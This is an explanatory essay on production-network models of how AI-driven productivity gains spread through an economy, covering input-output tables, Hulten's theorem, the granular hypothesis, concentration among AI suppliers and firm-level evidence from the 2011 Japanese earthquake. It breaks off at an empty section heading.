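# Production-network models of AI: how gains in some industries reach the rest of the economy

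## How an input-output table links industries to GDP

Production-network models treat an economy as a set of industries that buy from one another. Steelmakers buy electricity, hospitals buy software, and software firms buy legal advice, so a change in one industry's costs or orders can affect firms that have no direct dealings with it. The data come mostly from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry in a year, along with its wages, profits and sales to final users such as households and governments. Economists have worked with these tables since the 1930s, and some now use them to estimate which industries would gain, and how much gross domestic product (GDP) would rise, if artificial intelligence (AI) made one kind of work cheaper.

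An input-output table records last year's purchases, so it can't show how much of an accountant's work a machine can do. Economists estimate that separately, by scoring how far AI could do the tasks of each occupation. Once they have a figure for the initial saving, the table helps a great deal in working out who ends up with it. An invented economy with three industries shows how.

### Three industries and their purchases

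Suppose that business services (accounting, legal drafting, programming and the like), manufacturing and care (nursing homes, childcare) make up the whole economy. These are one year's transactions, in billions of dollars:

| Seller (row) / buyer (column) | Business services | Manufacturing | Care | Final users | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business services | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
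| Manufacturing | 10 | 60 | 20 | 110 | 200 |
| Care | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 | 50 | | |
| Profits | 20 | 50 | 20 | | |
| Total outlays | 100 | 200 | 100 | | |

A row shows where an industry's output goes, and a column shows what the industry pays for. Manufacturing sells 200 in total, including 110 to final users. It pays 40 to business services, 60 to other manufacturers and 50 in wages, which leaves 50 as profit. Care is the only industry that sells nothing to the others.

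An industry's value added is its sales minus its purchases from other producers. Value added is 80 in business services, 100 in manufacturing and 70 in care, which adds up to a GDP of 250. Sales to final users (40, 110 and 100) also add up to 250, because every dollar a final user spends ends up as somebody's wage or profit. Total sales are 400 because they also include the 150 that producers sold to one another, which is counted more than once. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, gives the example of iron ore, which is counted in the output of mining and again in the output of manufacturing as part of the steel.

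### From purchases to recipes

Divide each column by the industry's total sales and the table becomes a set of recipes. Manufacturing spends 40 of its 200 on business services, so a dollar's worth of manufactured goods takes 20 cents' worth of services. Wassily Leontief, the economist who devised the method, spoke of "cooking recipes" in *Structure of the World Economy* (1973), his Nobel lecture. Their formal name is technical coefficients, and economists write the whole set as a matrix A, in which the entry a_ij is the amount of industry i's product that industry j uses per unit of its own output:

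| A | Business services | Manufacturing | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business services | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Manufacturing | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Care | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using these coefficients to calculate a change assumes that an industry which doubles its output doubles every input and does not swap one input for another. *The Leontief-BLS partnership* (Kohli 2001), a history of the early American tables, reports that Leontief chose this simple form because he wanted to be able to find every parameter from available statistics. The assumption suits materials better than equipment. A bakery that makes more bread needs more flour but not necessarily more ovens. For this reason, the statisticians who built the American table for 1939 removed equipment purchases from each industry's inputs and put them in a separate column.

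If households want 10 billion more of care, the care industry must buy 1 billion more from business services and 2 billion more from manufacturing. To make this extra output, those two industries order another 0.5 billion from business services and 0.7 billion from manufacturing. The next round adds 0.19 billion and 0.26 billion, and the rounds shrink quickly. In total, business services makes about 1.8 billion more and manufacturing about 3.1 billion more.

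Nobody has to add up the rounds by hand. Write x for the list of total outputs and d for the list of sales to final users. Everything an industry makes goes either to other producers or to final users, so

x = Ax + d, and therefore x = (I − A)⁻¹ d,

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. The matrix (I − A)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse. It equals the endless sum I + A + A² + A³ + …, in which each power of A stands for one more round of orders. For the three industries it is:

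| Leontief inverse | Business services | Manufacturing | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business services | 1.148 | 0.328 | 0.180 |
| Manufacturing | 0.164 | 1.475 | 0.311 |
| Care | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

Each entry gives the output that the row industry must produce, directly and indirectly, per unit of final demand for the column industry's product. Multiplying the matrix by final sales of 40, 110 and 100 gives back the total sales of 100, 200 and 100. Papers differ in how they lay out the table. *Sandpile Economics* (Vallarino, 2026) puts suppliers in rows, as here, while *Production Networks* (Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2019), a standard survey of the field, puts buyers in rows, which swaps rows and columns in everything derived from the table.

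### Orders travel upstream

An industry's suppliers are upstream of it, and its customers are downstream. A change in demand travels upstream, and the columns of the Leontief inverse trace it. Multiplying the care column (0.180, 0.311, 1.000) by ten gives the effect, in billions, of the households' extra 10 billion of demand for care. If the extra demand were for business services instead, manufacturing would gain 1.6 billion of orders and care would gain nothing, because neither of the other industries buys care.

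Leontief began his American input-output tables at Harvard in 1932. *Wassily Leontief and the discovery of the input-output approach* (Bjerkholt, 2016) traces the method to two articles of 1936 and 1937 and a book of 1941. The first tables, for 1919 and 1929, had 44 sectors, and Leontief left almost a fifth of gross output in a sector labelled "undistributed" because he lacked data. Policymakers showed little interest in the tables until the war. Then, in an early official use of the method, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hired Leontief and built a larger table for 1939 because it was worried about what would happen to jobs when the government stopped buying tanks and ships.

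In 1945 many people expected a slump that would leave steel mills idle. The Bureau's economists worked out how much steel went into cars and buildings and concluded that even the enlarged wartime capacity might be too small. Leontief later cited the Bureau's accurate forecast of strong steel demand as evidence that the method worked. It is some evidence, but the forecast also relied on an assumption of pent-up demand for construction, which did not come from the table. The economists knew their results depended on such assumptions. Kohli notes that when they published employment projections for 1950, they said these were not unconditional forecasts, only the consequences of stated assumptions.

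Demand calculations also assume that idle workers and machines are available to meet new orders. Only then does the extra 10 billion spent on care raise GDP by 10 billion, as in the arithmetic above. In an economy that already employs everyone, producing more care means producing less of something else. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi include this tradeoff in their model, where the government pays for its extra purchases with taxes and households cut their own consumption.

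### Cost savings travel downstream

An improvement in what AI can do mostly begins as a fall in cost, and costs follow a different set of equations. The price of an industry's product has to cover the inputs it buys plus the wages and profits it pays out. For industry j,

p_j = Σ_i p_i a_ij + v_j,

where v_j is value added per unit of output. So when one input gets cheaper, the products that contain it get cheaper, and then the products that contain those.

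Suppose business services becomes 10% more productive in its use of all inputs, so that the same staff, offices, software and supplies yield 10% more output. Its price falls by about 10% at first. Manufacturing spends 20 cents of each dollar on business services, so its costs fall by 2%, while care spends 10 cents, so its costs fall by 1%. In the second round, manufacturers buy from each other at lower prices, care buys cheaper goods, and business services pays less for its own inputs. After all the rounds, the price of business services is down by about 11.5%, manufactured goods by 3.3% and care by 1.8%. These figures are the first row of the Leontief inverse multiplied by the initial 10%. The same matrix can therefore be used to trace both kinds of change, reading down the columns for demand and along the rows for costs.

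The contrast is sharpest for care. Extra demand for care raises demand for the output of both other industries. A 10% productivity gain in care lowers the price of care by 10% but doesn't lower any other price, because no producer uses care as an input.

*Networks and macroeconomic shocks*, a VoxEU column on research into such effects, uses tyres and cars as an example. A productivity gain in tyres affects the car industry, while government spending on cars affects the tyre industry. The researchers examined four historical shocks to industries, two to supply and two to demand, and found the pattern their model predicts.

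The one-way flow is still an idealisation. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi trace it to three features of the benchmark model: constant returns to scale, a single basic input (labour), and Cobb-Douglas production and preferences, under which buyers always spend the same fraction of their budget on each input. The third feature matters a great deal. What happens without it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers replace one input with another when relative prices change. If services become 1% cheaper relative to goods and buyers raise the ratio of services to goods by 2%, the elasticity is 2. In the Cobb-Douglas case the elasticity is exactly 1, so changes in quantity offset changes in price and spending shares stay constant. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and spending shifts away from the input that became cheaper and towards the others.

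Suppose a nursing home treats scheduling software and hospital beds as complements. When software gets cheaper, the home spends a larger share of its money on beds, so a manufacturer gets new orders because of a saving that began in business services. If the home treats the two as substitutes, the manufacturer loses orders. So it is clear which industries gain through prices, but much less clear which gain sales or jobs. In the Cobb-Douglas benchmark, the output of the three industries grows by 11.5%, 3.3% and 1.8%, each keeps its old share of spending, and no workers move. The gains go to whoever buys the products. The modeller assumes that workers stay where they are, so this is not a finding about AI and employment.

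### How much GDP rises

Final users now pay less for everything. They spend 16% of their money on business services, 44% on manufactured goods and 40% on care. Weighting the three price falls by these shares gives 1.8 percentage points from services bought directly, 1.4 from services used in making manufactured goods and 0.7 from services used in providing care. Before rounding, these add up to 4%. If labour and capital earn the same incomes as before, those incomes buy 4% more, so real GDP is 4% higher. Using only the 16% share of final sales would give an estimate of 1.6%.

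Domar weights give the same number in far fewer steps. An industry's Domar weight is its sales divided by GDP. The weights here are 100/250 = 0.40 for business services, 200/250 = 0.80 for manufacturing and 100/250 = 0.40 for care. Multiplying a 10% gain by a weight of 0.40 gives 4%.

The weights are named after Evsey Domar. In *On the Measurement of Technological Change*, Domar (1961) notes that several American studies had credited technological progress with 80–90% of the growth of output per unit of labour. He proposes the neutral name "Residual" for what is really a mixture of better techniques, better education, economies of scale and much else. Economists today usually call it total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output per unit of all inputs combined. Domar used the weights to add up the residuals of separate industries into one for the whole economy when industries use each other's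 products.

The weights sum to 1.6, rather than 1, because sales total 400 and GDP is 250. A 1% gain in every industry raises GDP by 1.6%, because a manufacturer gains from its own improvement and again from cheaper services and parts. The sum varies by place and over time. In *An empirical analysis of the global input–output network and its evolution*, Grazzini and Spelta (2022) fitted a model of this kind to data for 56 sectors in 44 countries. They found that the expected effect on world GDP of a shock to a randomly chosen sector grew between 2000 and 2014, because producers came to rely more on purchased inputs. They offer the figure as an index of fragility and caution against reading it as a forecast.

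Syrquin (1987), in *Growth accounting with intermediate inputs and the transmission of technical change*, considered the supposed magnification "more illusory than real", because one can measure industry productivity in a way that makes the weights sum to 1, which removes the extra 0.6. The effect on GDP is the same under either measure, as the example shows. A 10% gain on all inputs in business services saves about 10 billion. Measured against the industry's value added of 80 billion, the same saving is a gain of 12.5%. Value added in business services is 32% of GDP, so the gain in GDP is 0.32 × 12.5%, which is again 4%.

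Readers cannot work out how much "a 10% productivity gain from AI" would raise GDP without knowing which costs the 10% refers to. If AI makes only the staff of business services 10% more productive and does nothing for offices or purchased inputs, the saving is 10% of a wage bill of 60 billion, or 6 billion, and GDP rises by 2.4% rather than 4%.

### Hulten's theorem

Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that the shortcut of using sales works for a very wide class of economies, not just the one in this table. The result is now called Hulten's theorem. In an efficient economy with a fixed supply of labour and capital, a small productivity gain in an industry raises GDP by the gain times the industry's Domar weight.

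The reasoning is short. Let industry i become 1% more productive, and leave every worker, machine and delivery of materials where it was. The industry turns out 1% more. No producer has changed its purchases, so final users can have all of the extra output, which at going prices is worth 1% of the industry's sales. Next, let people rearrange things to suit the new conditions. In an efficient economy the last hour of work is worth as much in manufacturing as in care, and the last tonne of steel is worth the same to every user. Moving a little of either therefore adds about as much in one place as it takes away in another. What remains is of the order of the square of the shock, which for a small shock is negligible. (This is the envelope theorem of calculus at work.) Dividing by GDP gives

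percentage change in GDP = (sales of industry i ÷ GDP) × percentage change in its productivity.

An industry's place in the network affects the result only through its sales, whether it sells to everyone or to a single customer. Sales already reflect the network. The 0.40 for business services is its direct and indirect role in each final product, taken from the first row of the Leontief inverse and weighted by final spending (1.148 × 0.16 + 0.328 × 0.44 + 0.180 × 0.40). According to an essay in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021), the generality of the theorem led economists for a while to play down production networks altogether. That was reasonable for estimating the effect of a small shock on total GDP, but economists still need the table to find out where the savings go.

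Hulten's theorem gives the total gain from productivity growth but not how that gain is distributed. Hulten compares this to a tax. A government may levy an excise on one product, but who bears it depends on how every market adjusts. Similarly, productivity growth that originates in one industry may mainly benefit the customers of another.

### When the conditions fail

The first condition is efficiency, and real economies fall well short of it. In an efficient economy, the profits in the three-industry table would be an ordinary return on capital. If part of the 50 billion in manufacturing profits is instead a markup that firms charge because they face little competition, manufacturing is too small, so an extra worker there would produce more value than the same worker elsewhere. A productivity gain in business services would then raise GDP by less than 4% if it drew workers out of manufacturing,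 and by more than 4% if it pushed workers into it. EconomicDynamics reports an estimate that removing markups would have raised American TFP by about 20% in 2015. With distortions of that size, movements of workers and capital between firms can affect GDP as much as the original improvement does. Calculating their effect requires the full network and the elasticities, which the theorem makes unnecessary when the economy is efficient.

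The second condition, a fixed supply of labour and capital, lets us infer the change in GDP from the change in productivity. If people respond to higher incomes by working less, TFP still rises by 4% but measured GDP rises by less. Capital matters more over time, because part of the gain goes into buildings and equipment, which raise output in later years. Ho, Lashkari and Sarte (2026) show in *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?* that the theorem requires only production efficiency, whatever consumers prefer. They also show that the Domar weight captures only the effect on GDP at the time of the shock. In their model of the United States, 93% of construction's Domar weight reflects the later effect of investment, while 90% of the weight of food and accommodation reflects immediate consumption. Two industries of equal size can therefore have quite different effects on GDP after three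 years.

The last condition is that the shock is small, because sales shares change with prices. If services and goods are complements, the business services industry's share of spending shrinks as its price falls. Its Domar weight then drops below 0.40, and each further gain adds less to GDP than the one before. When an essential input becomes scarce, its weight rises, and the loss to GDP is larger than an estimate based on its share before the shock.

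Economists call the Domar calculation a first-order estimate because it holds shares at their values before the shock. In the Cobb-Douglas case the shares never change, so the weights are valid for shocks of any size when changes are measured in logarithms. A 10% productivity gain in business services then multiplies GDP by 1.1 to the power 0.4, an increase of 3.9%, which is close to the first-order estimate of 4%. If inputs are complements, the result differs only slightly from the Cobb-Douglas case for a 10% gain, but the difference can be very large if AI cuts the cost of some kinds of work to a tenth or a hundredth of its current level.

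The 10% is still an assumption. Leontief's demonstration model of the world economy in his Nobel lecture had 29 unknowns and only 17 equations, so he had to fix 12 values from outside information. He drew no factual conclusions from the results because his input figures were fictitious. An estimate of AI's effect on GDP also depends on a number that no input-output table contains.

Hulten was explaining growth over years and decades. Long and Plosser (1983), in *Real Business Cycles*, used the same kind of model to study booms and recessions. In their model, many industries use one another's products, and each industry has its own random changes in productivity. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi use a static version of that model as their benchmark, and much of the later literature starts from it. One obvious difficulty is that if hundreds of industries have good and bad years independently, we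 would expect most of the ups and downs to cancel out before they reach GDP.

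## Giant firms and hub industries: why some shocks do not average out

Suppose an economy has a million firms of equal size, and each firm's growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 12%, independently of the rest. The standard deviation of total growth is then 12% divided by the square root of a million, or 0.012%. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) compares this with actual GDP fluctuations of around 1%, more than eighty times as large. Such calculations persuaded most macroeconomists that recessions must come from events that hit every firm at once, such as wars or changes in monetary policy.

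In the late 1990s, the economists Michael Horvath and Bill Dupor disagreed about whether the argument also applies to industries. Using a model with 36 sectors, Horvath found that shocks to separate industries could account for much of the business cycle. Dupor objected that the result came from the small number of sectors. With a hundred times as many, the square-root rule would make the fluctuations ten times smaller. The objection is serious because statisticians choose how finely to divide an economy into industries, and their choice can't affect how deep its recessions are.

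### A few firms are very large

Gabaix's answer is that the square-root rule fails when some firms are enormous. If every firm has the same volatility σ (the standard deviation of its yearly productivity growth) and the shocks are independent, Hulten's theorem implies

volatility of TFP = σ × h, where h = √(D₁² + D₂² + … + D_N²)

and D₁, D₂ and so on are the firms' Domar weights. Because the formula squares the weights, the largest firms dominate the sum. A single firm with sales of 5% of GDP and a volatility of 12% would by itself give aggregate productivity a volatility of 0.6%, which is fifty times the figure for the million equal firms together.

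A distribution has a fat tail when very large values are rare but not negligible. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average. American firm sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which firms with more than 10,000 workers are about a tenth as common as firms with more than 1,000. Gabaix proves that under Zipf's law, GDP volatility is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of firms, rather than to its square root. Increasing the number of firms from one million to 100 million would therefore reduce volatility by only a quarter, compared with nine-tenths under the square-root rule. In Gabaix's simulations of a million such firms, h is typically 12%, which gives a GDP volatility of 1.4%.

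Gabaix's granular hypothesis is that much of the business cycle comes from the largest firms, the "grains" of the economy. It requires big firms to be about as volatile as small ones. Gabaix assumes that a new shop does well or badly along with the company that opens it. If Walmart's thousands of shops were unrelated, their good and bad years would mostly cancel out within the company.

For the United States in 2008, Gabaix puts h at 5.3%. Multiplying this by the volatility of sales per employee at the 100 largest firms, about 12%, gives a TFP volatility of 0.63%. Gabaix then multiplies by 2.6, because people work more and firms use more capital when productivity is high, and arrives at a GDP volatility of 1.7%, roughly what the data show. But the 2.6 is an average of three theoretical values, 1.5, 1.8 and 4.5. The lowest would give a GDP volatility of just under 1% and the highest almost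 3%. The calibration therefore makes it plausible that large firms matter, but leaves the size of their effect uncertain.

The effect should be stronger in small countries. Gabaix cites an OECD analysis that attributes 1.6 percentage points of Finland's growth in 2000 to Nokia. He also gives an average h of 22% across countries. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) find that shocks to large firms help explain why smaller economies and economies more open to trade are more volatile.

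### Testing the hypothesis

Gabaix tested the idea on the 100 largest listed American firms outside energy and finance, using data for 1952 to 2008. For each year, he subtracted average productivity growth from each firm's own growth, multiplied the difference by the firm's sales as a share of GDP, and added up the results. This sum, the granular residual, accounts statistically for about a third of the variation in GDP growth.

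The ten-week strike at General Motors in 1970 directly lowered GDP by 0.5%. GM's sales had been 2.5% of GDP the year before, and its sales per worker fell by about 20% relative to the rest of its industry. With a multiplier of 3, which Gabaix estimates from the same data, the strike would account for about half of that year's shortfall in growth.

It is much harder to tell in general whether a large firm is driving the economy or responding to it. GM accounts for 91% of the granular residual in 1974, which Gabaix attributes to higher oil prices hurting sales of cars with poor mileage. The oil price increase was a common shock to which GM was unusually exposed, and subtracting the industry's average growth did not remove its effect. Gabaix acknowledges the problem and calls the results provisional.

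More recent work challenges the 12% figure. Gabaix knew of evidence that volatility declines with size among listed firms, but suspected that the decline might vanish in data on all firms. *Revisiting the Origins of Business Cycles With the Size-Variance Relationship* (Yeh, 2025) uses confidential Census records of every American employer and finds that large firms are less volatile than small ones. This weakens the granular effect, which the largest firms drive. Yeh estimates that granularity can account for 15% of US fluctuations, against about 35% in earlier studies. The published paper describes 15% as a lower bound, while Yeh's summary for general readers, *Can an Individual Large Firm Impact the U.S. Business Cycle?* (2021), gives it as "at most" 15%. It is probably best read as a rough central figure. Either way, most of the business cycle would need some other explanation.

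### Hub suppliers

*The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) shows how purchases between industries can produce the same failure of averaging. Its simplest example is a star-shaped network, in which one industry, the hub, supplies all the others. If purchased inputs make up 55% of costs, about the American average, the hub accounts for about 55% of all sales in the economy whether it has ten customers or ten thousand. Dividing its customers into finer categories therefore does not reduce the effect of a bad year at the hub on the whole economy.

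They also prove a partial converse. If no industry is disproportionately important as a supplier, and purchased inputs are not too large a part of production, shocks cancel at the square-root rate. Dupor's argument is therefore correct for balanced economies of this kind. Whether shocks cancel depends on how unequal industries are as suppliers. Horvath had conjectured that shocks survive because input-output tables are sparse, meaning that most industries buy from only a few others. But shocks still cancel in a ring, where each industry buys from a single neighbour and the table is as sparse as it could be.

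An industry can also be a hub indirectly, by supplying other hubs. In November 2008 the chief executive of Ford, Alan Mulally, asked the US Senate to help Ford's rivals General Motors and Chrysler. The three companies shared so many suppliers that the collapse of either rival could have disrupted Ford's production within days. Acemoglu and colleagues show that two economies can have the same number of large direct suppliers and very different volatility, depending on whether those suppliers rely on a common supplier.

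The detailed US tables for 1972 to 2002 list 417 to 529 industries, depending on the year, and wholesale trade, real estate, electric power and steel are among the largest direct suppliers. At this level of detail, the measured network makes the aggregate effect of industry shocks about twice as large as it would be if all industries were equal. Under the square-root rule, moving from the 1972 table with 84 industries to the one with 483 should have reduced the effect by 58%, but the actual reduction was 29%.

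The paper also extrapolates to an economy of 2,295 industries, each with a volatility of 5.8%. A balanced network would give GDP a volatility of 0.1%, while the paper's estimated network gives 1.8%, close to the actual figure of about 2%. I would put much less weight on this result than on the twofold increase, because no American table is that detailed and the calculation treats a theoretical limit on how fast volatility can fall as an exact formula. The paper describes the exercise as "merely suggestive".

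An industry's sales already reflect its place in the network, so Gabaix's calculation applies to hub industries as well as giant firms. But the network also determines which industries rise and fall together.

### Common shocks and industry shocks

If steel, cars and machinery all decline in the same quarter, it can therefore be hard to tell from the data whether a rise in interest rates hurt all three or trouble in steel spread to its customers.

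In *Sectoral vs. Aggregate Shocks*, Foerster, Sarte and Watson (2011) tried to separate shocks to individual industries from shocks common to all of them, using data on American industrial production in 117 industries from 1972 to 2007. Annualized quarterly growth in total production had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points. If the industries had moved independently, it would have been 1.9. So most of the volatility comes from industries moving together.

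A purely statistical method attributes 87% of the variance of quarterly growth after 1983 to common factors, but it counts a steel shock that spreads through the network as common. The study therefore uses a model in which industries sell each other materials and capital goods. From each industry's output, it infers the productivity changes that would have produced that output, then looks for common factors in those changes. Measured this way, common shocks account for 81% of the variance in 1972–83 and 50% in 1984–2007. The journal version, *Sectoral versus aggregate shocks* (2011), attributes the decline to smaller common shocks, while industry shocks stayed about as large as before. Shocks to semiconductors and other electronic components were the second most important industry shocks of the later period, just behind those to iron and steel.

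The split depends on how the model treats investment. If each industry makes its own capital goods, the industry share after 1983 is about 30%, as in the 2008 version of *Sectoral vs. Aggregate Shocks*. If industries buy capital goods from each other, the share is half. The split also depends on how easily industries can replace one input with another. Enghin Atalay, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How important are sectoral shocks?* (2017), estimates that inputs from different industries are complements, and therefore attributes at least half of the volatility of total output to industry shocks.

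When Foerster and colleagues gave every industry equal weight, the volatility of total industrial production rose from 5.8 to 6.9 points. This fits poorly with the granular view, since it means differences in industry size can't be the main reason industrial production fluctuates. The result doesn't settle whether size differences matter among individual firms or in services.

It is also unclear what the common shocks were. Ho and colleagues report that measured productivity growth hardly moves together at all across American industries in the postwar data. But in the model that Foerster and colleagues use, every disturbance is a change in productivity, so a credit squeeze that hurt all industries would show up as a common productivity shock. If the common shocks were of this kind, a technology that raised productivity in most industries at once would have few precedents in the data that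 economists use to calibrate these models.

### How concentrated are AI's suppliers?

AI depends on a chain of suppliers, and some links in the chain have very few firms. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), divides the chain into five layers: computing power, infrastructure such as cloud services, data, models and applications.

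- **Chips.** According to the credit insurer Atradius, the firms that make key AI hardware hold over 80% of the world market for AI chips. Production depends especially on Nvidia for design, on TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing, and on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the most advanced chips.
- **Cloud computing.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, as CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports from Synergy Research Group's data. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives 63% for the third quarter of 2025, and 61% two years before that. Some of the latest jump may reflect a difference in what the figures cover.
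- **Models.** Frost and colleagues measure deals here, not sales. In 2020–24 the large listed American AI companies accounted for nearly 70% of AI companies' investments and other deals in the market for models.

Frost and colleagues also find that the AI giants accounted for 21% of capital spending and 11% of revenue among listed non-financial American companies at the end of 2024. In Korea the figures were 26% and 12%. Citing Acemoglu and colleagues, they say trouble at such firms could make the whole economy more volatile. But the revenue figures cover everything the companies sell, including Apple's phones and Amazon's retail business, so they overstate AI's share of revenue.

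A firm can also have a large market share but a small Domar weight. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* puts the share of Amazon, the market leader, at 28% of the cloud market in the last quarter of 2025. That is about $130 billion in revenue a year, in a world economy of well over $100 trillion. If Amazon's cloud became 10% less productive for a year, the first-order estimate of the loss would be about 0.01% of world GDP, which is too small to cause a world recession.

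I think the shared dependence further upstream is more worrying. A bank can protect itself against an outage at Amazon by keeping a second contract with Microsoft or Google. That contract helps much less during a long stoppage at TSMC if both cloud providers are waiting for chips from the same factories. The three carmakers were in the same position in 2008. Market shares in cloud computing don't measure this dependence.

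### Why a capability gain needs no granular argument

If AI makes every industry in the three-industry economy 1% more productive, GDP rises by 1.6%. Dividing the industries more finely doesn't change this result, because all the parts improve together and no losses offset the gains.

More generally, we can write the productivity change in industry i as b_i c + e_i, where c is an improvement in what AI can do, b_i is how strongly the industry responds to it, and e_i is whatever else happens to that industry. The change in GDP is then approximately

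c × (D₁b₁ + D₂b₂ + …) + (D₁e₁ + D₂e₂ + …).

Horvath and Dupor disagreed about the second bracket, which giant firms and hub industries stop from averaging out. The first bracket doesn't average out even if all firms are tiny and no industry is a hub. Scepticism about the granular hypothesis, perhaps because of Yeh's results, is therefore not a reason to expect a smaller effect from AI capabilities.

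A capability gain often starts at one company, so it is easy to confuse a gain in that company's own efficiency with a gain in its customers' productivity. Imagine a model developer with sales of 0.1% of GDP. If it becomes 10% more efficient at supplying work that its customers already buy, the first-order gain is 0.01% of GDP. If its new model instead makes staff in law firms, hospitals and banks 10% more productive, and these staff earn 10% of GDP, the gain is 1% of GDP, a hundred times as much. The second gain is weighted by the staff's earnings rather than the developer's past sales because the improvement happens in the customers' own work.

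Some shocks hit a single supplier, such as a fire at a chip factory, a cloud outage, the bankruptcy of a model developer, export controls that cut off one manufacturer, or one company's decision to cancel its data centres. The effect of such a shock depends heavily on the supplier's size and its position in the network. A general fall in the cost of programming or legal drafting is a common shock, even if one laboratory makes it possible some months before its rivals do.

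Some events fall in between. If a security flaw forced a developer to withdraw a model that thousands of companies had built into their products, the trouble would begin at one supplier and reach many industries on the same day. The cost would depend mostly on how quickly those companies could switch to another model, which sales figures don't measure.

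## The 2011 Japanese earthquake: a shock followed from firm to firm

Economists can tell where the disruption from an earthquake began without using a model. The damage depends on where a firm is, not on how well its business was doing. Some firms hundreds of kilometres away have suppliers or customers in the damaged area, while their neighbours have none. Comparing these two groups of distant firms shows how far the disruption spreads through purchases between firms.

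On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off northeast Japan set off a tsunami and the nuclear accident at Fukushima. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output. Their growth was 2.2 percentage points lower in the next fiscal year than in the one before. That alone would have lowered national growth by about 0.1 points (0.046 × 2.2), but national growth fell by about 0.4 points. Broken supply chains might explain the gap, but national growth changes for many reasons, so testing this explanation requires data on individual firms.

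### Customers' customers and suppliers' suppliers

*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020) uses the records of a Japanese credit-reporting agency. Firms tell the agency who their suppliers and customers are when they want a credit report or hope to qualify as a supplier. The records cover about half of all Japanese firms, including nearly all those with more than five employees. A firm can name at most 24 suppliers and 24 customers, but the researchers added the links that other firms reported, so the largest companies have thousands of links. The average firm has about five suppliers and five customers.

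The researchers identified 20,861 firms with headquarters in the disaster area and counted how many steps separated every other firm from them. A firm that bought from the area was one step downstream, and its own customers were two steps downstream. The comparison group was firms at least five steps away. To exclude the effects of direct damage, the researchers dropped the remaining firms in the four prefectures, and they compared firms within the same industry and prefecture. In effect, they compared two machine makers in Osaka, one of which had a supplier in the disaster area.

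This is how much more slowly the linked firms' sales grew in the year after the earthquake, in percentage points:

| Steps from the disaster area | Customers | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Firms inside the disaster area grew 3.3 percentage points more slowly than firms in the rest of Japan, many of which were themselves short of parts or orders. The estimated slowdown was larger for customers of the disaster-area firms, but it was measured against a different comparison group.

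Power cuts could also explain the losses, because they lasted into the summer and affected a much wider area than the tsunami. But eastern Japan's grid runs at 50 hertz and western Japan's at 60, and little electricity can cross between them, so the west had no shortage. Direct customers there still lost 4.3 percentage points of growth, and direct suppliers lost 3.0. The effects disappeared when the researchers shuffled the links between firms at random.

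The records give the address of a firm's headquarters but not of its plants, so some "distant" customers may have owned damaged factories. Among firms with a single plant, the one-step effect is 2.3 points for both customers and suppliers. But the firms in this group with links to the area had been growing faster than the others before the earthquake, so part of their slowdown may have been a return to normal.

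A loss of two or three percentage points is small compared with the ordinary ups and downs of a firm's sales, which are perhaps ten times as large. It matters because so many firms had some connection to the area, and hardly any were more than five steps away.

### From sales to GDP

These comparisons show how much worse linked firms did than unlinked ones, but they don't give a national total because the unlinked firms may have lost or gained too. To estimate the national effect, Carvalho and colleagues used a production-network model in which the disaster destroys part of each damaged firm's capital.

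They used the sales data to estimate two elasticities of substitution. The elasticity between a firm's purchased inputs and its own labour and capital was about 0.6, and the elasticity between one purchased input and another was about 1.2. Both are fairly close to 1, the Cobb-Douglas value, but the Cobb-Douglas benchmark can't reproduce what happened. Its fixed spending shares would leave the sales of a damaged firm's customers and suppliers unchanged relative to other firms' sales. With the estimated values, a firm that has lost machines spends a smaller share of its money on purchased inputs. This hurts its suppliers, so the rule that supply shocks travel only downstream fails in this case. The damaged firm's customers are also affected, because their products become more expensive and buyers turn to other products.

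In the model, the disaster reduced GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. If firms in the disaster area had traded only with each other, the loss would have been 0.21 points. Under Hulten's theorem, the network affects the first-order loss only through firms' sales. The smaller loss is consistent with this, because cutting the links also removes the damaged firms' sales to the rest of Japan, which are part of their Domar weights.

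Nobody can check the 0.47-point estimate against the national accounts, because Japan's annual growth had a standard deviation of 2.4 points in the preceding decade. The estimate also assumes that every firm in the area lost 32.5% of its capital, the midpoint of a range from 22% to 43% based on government figures. The credit records show whether two firms trade but not how much, so the researchers estimated the size of each purchase from industry averages in Japan's input-output table.

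The model also forecasts the effects of a large earthquake that seismologists expect in the Tokai region of central Japan. In the mildest of five scenarios, the earthquake damages 27,812 firms and lowers GDP growth by 0.48 percentage points. In the worst, it damages 95,640 firms and lowers growth by 2.17 points. Carvalho and colleagues attribute the larger losses than in 2011 to Tokai's position at the centre of Japanese manufacturing. But the worst scenario involves 4.6 times as many damaged firms as the 2011 disaster and a loss 4.6 times as large, so the number of firms alone could explain the difference.

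### Parts that nobody else makes

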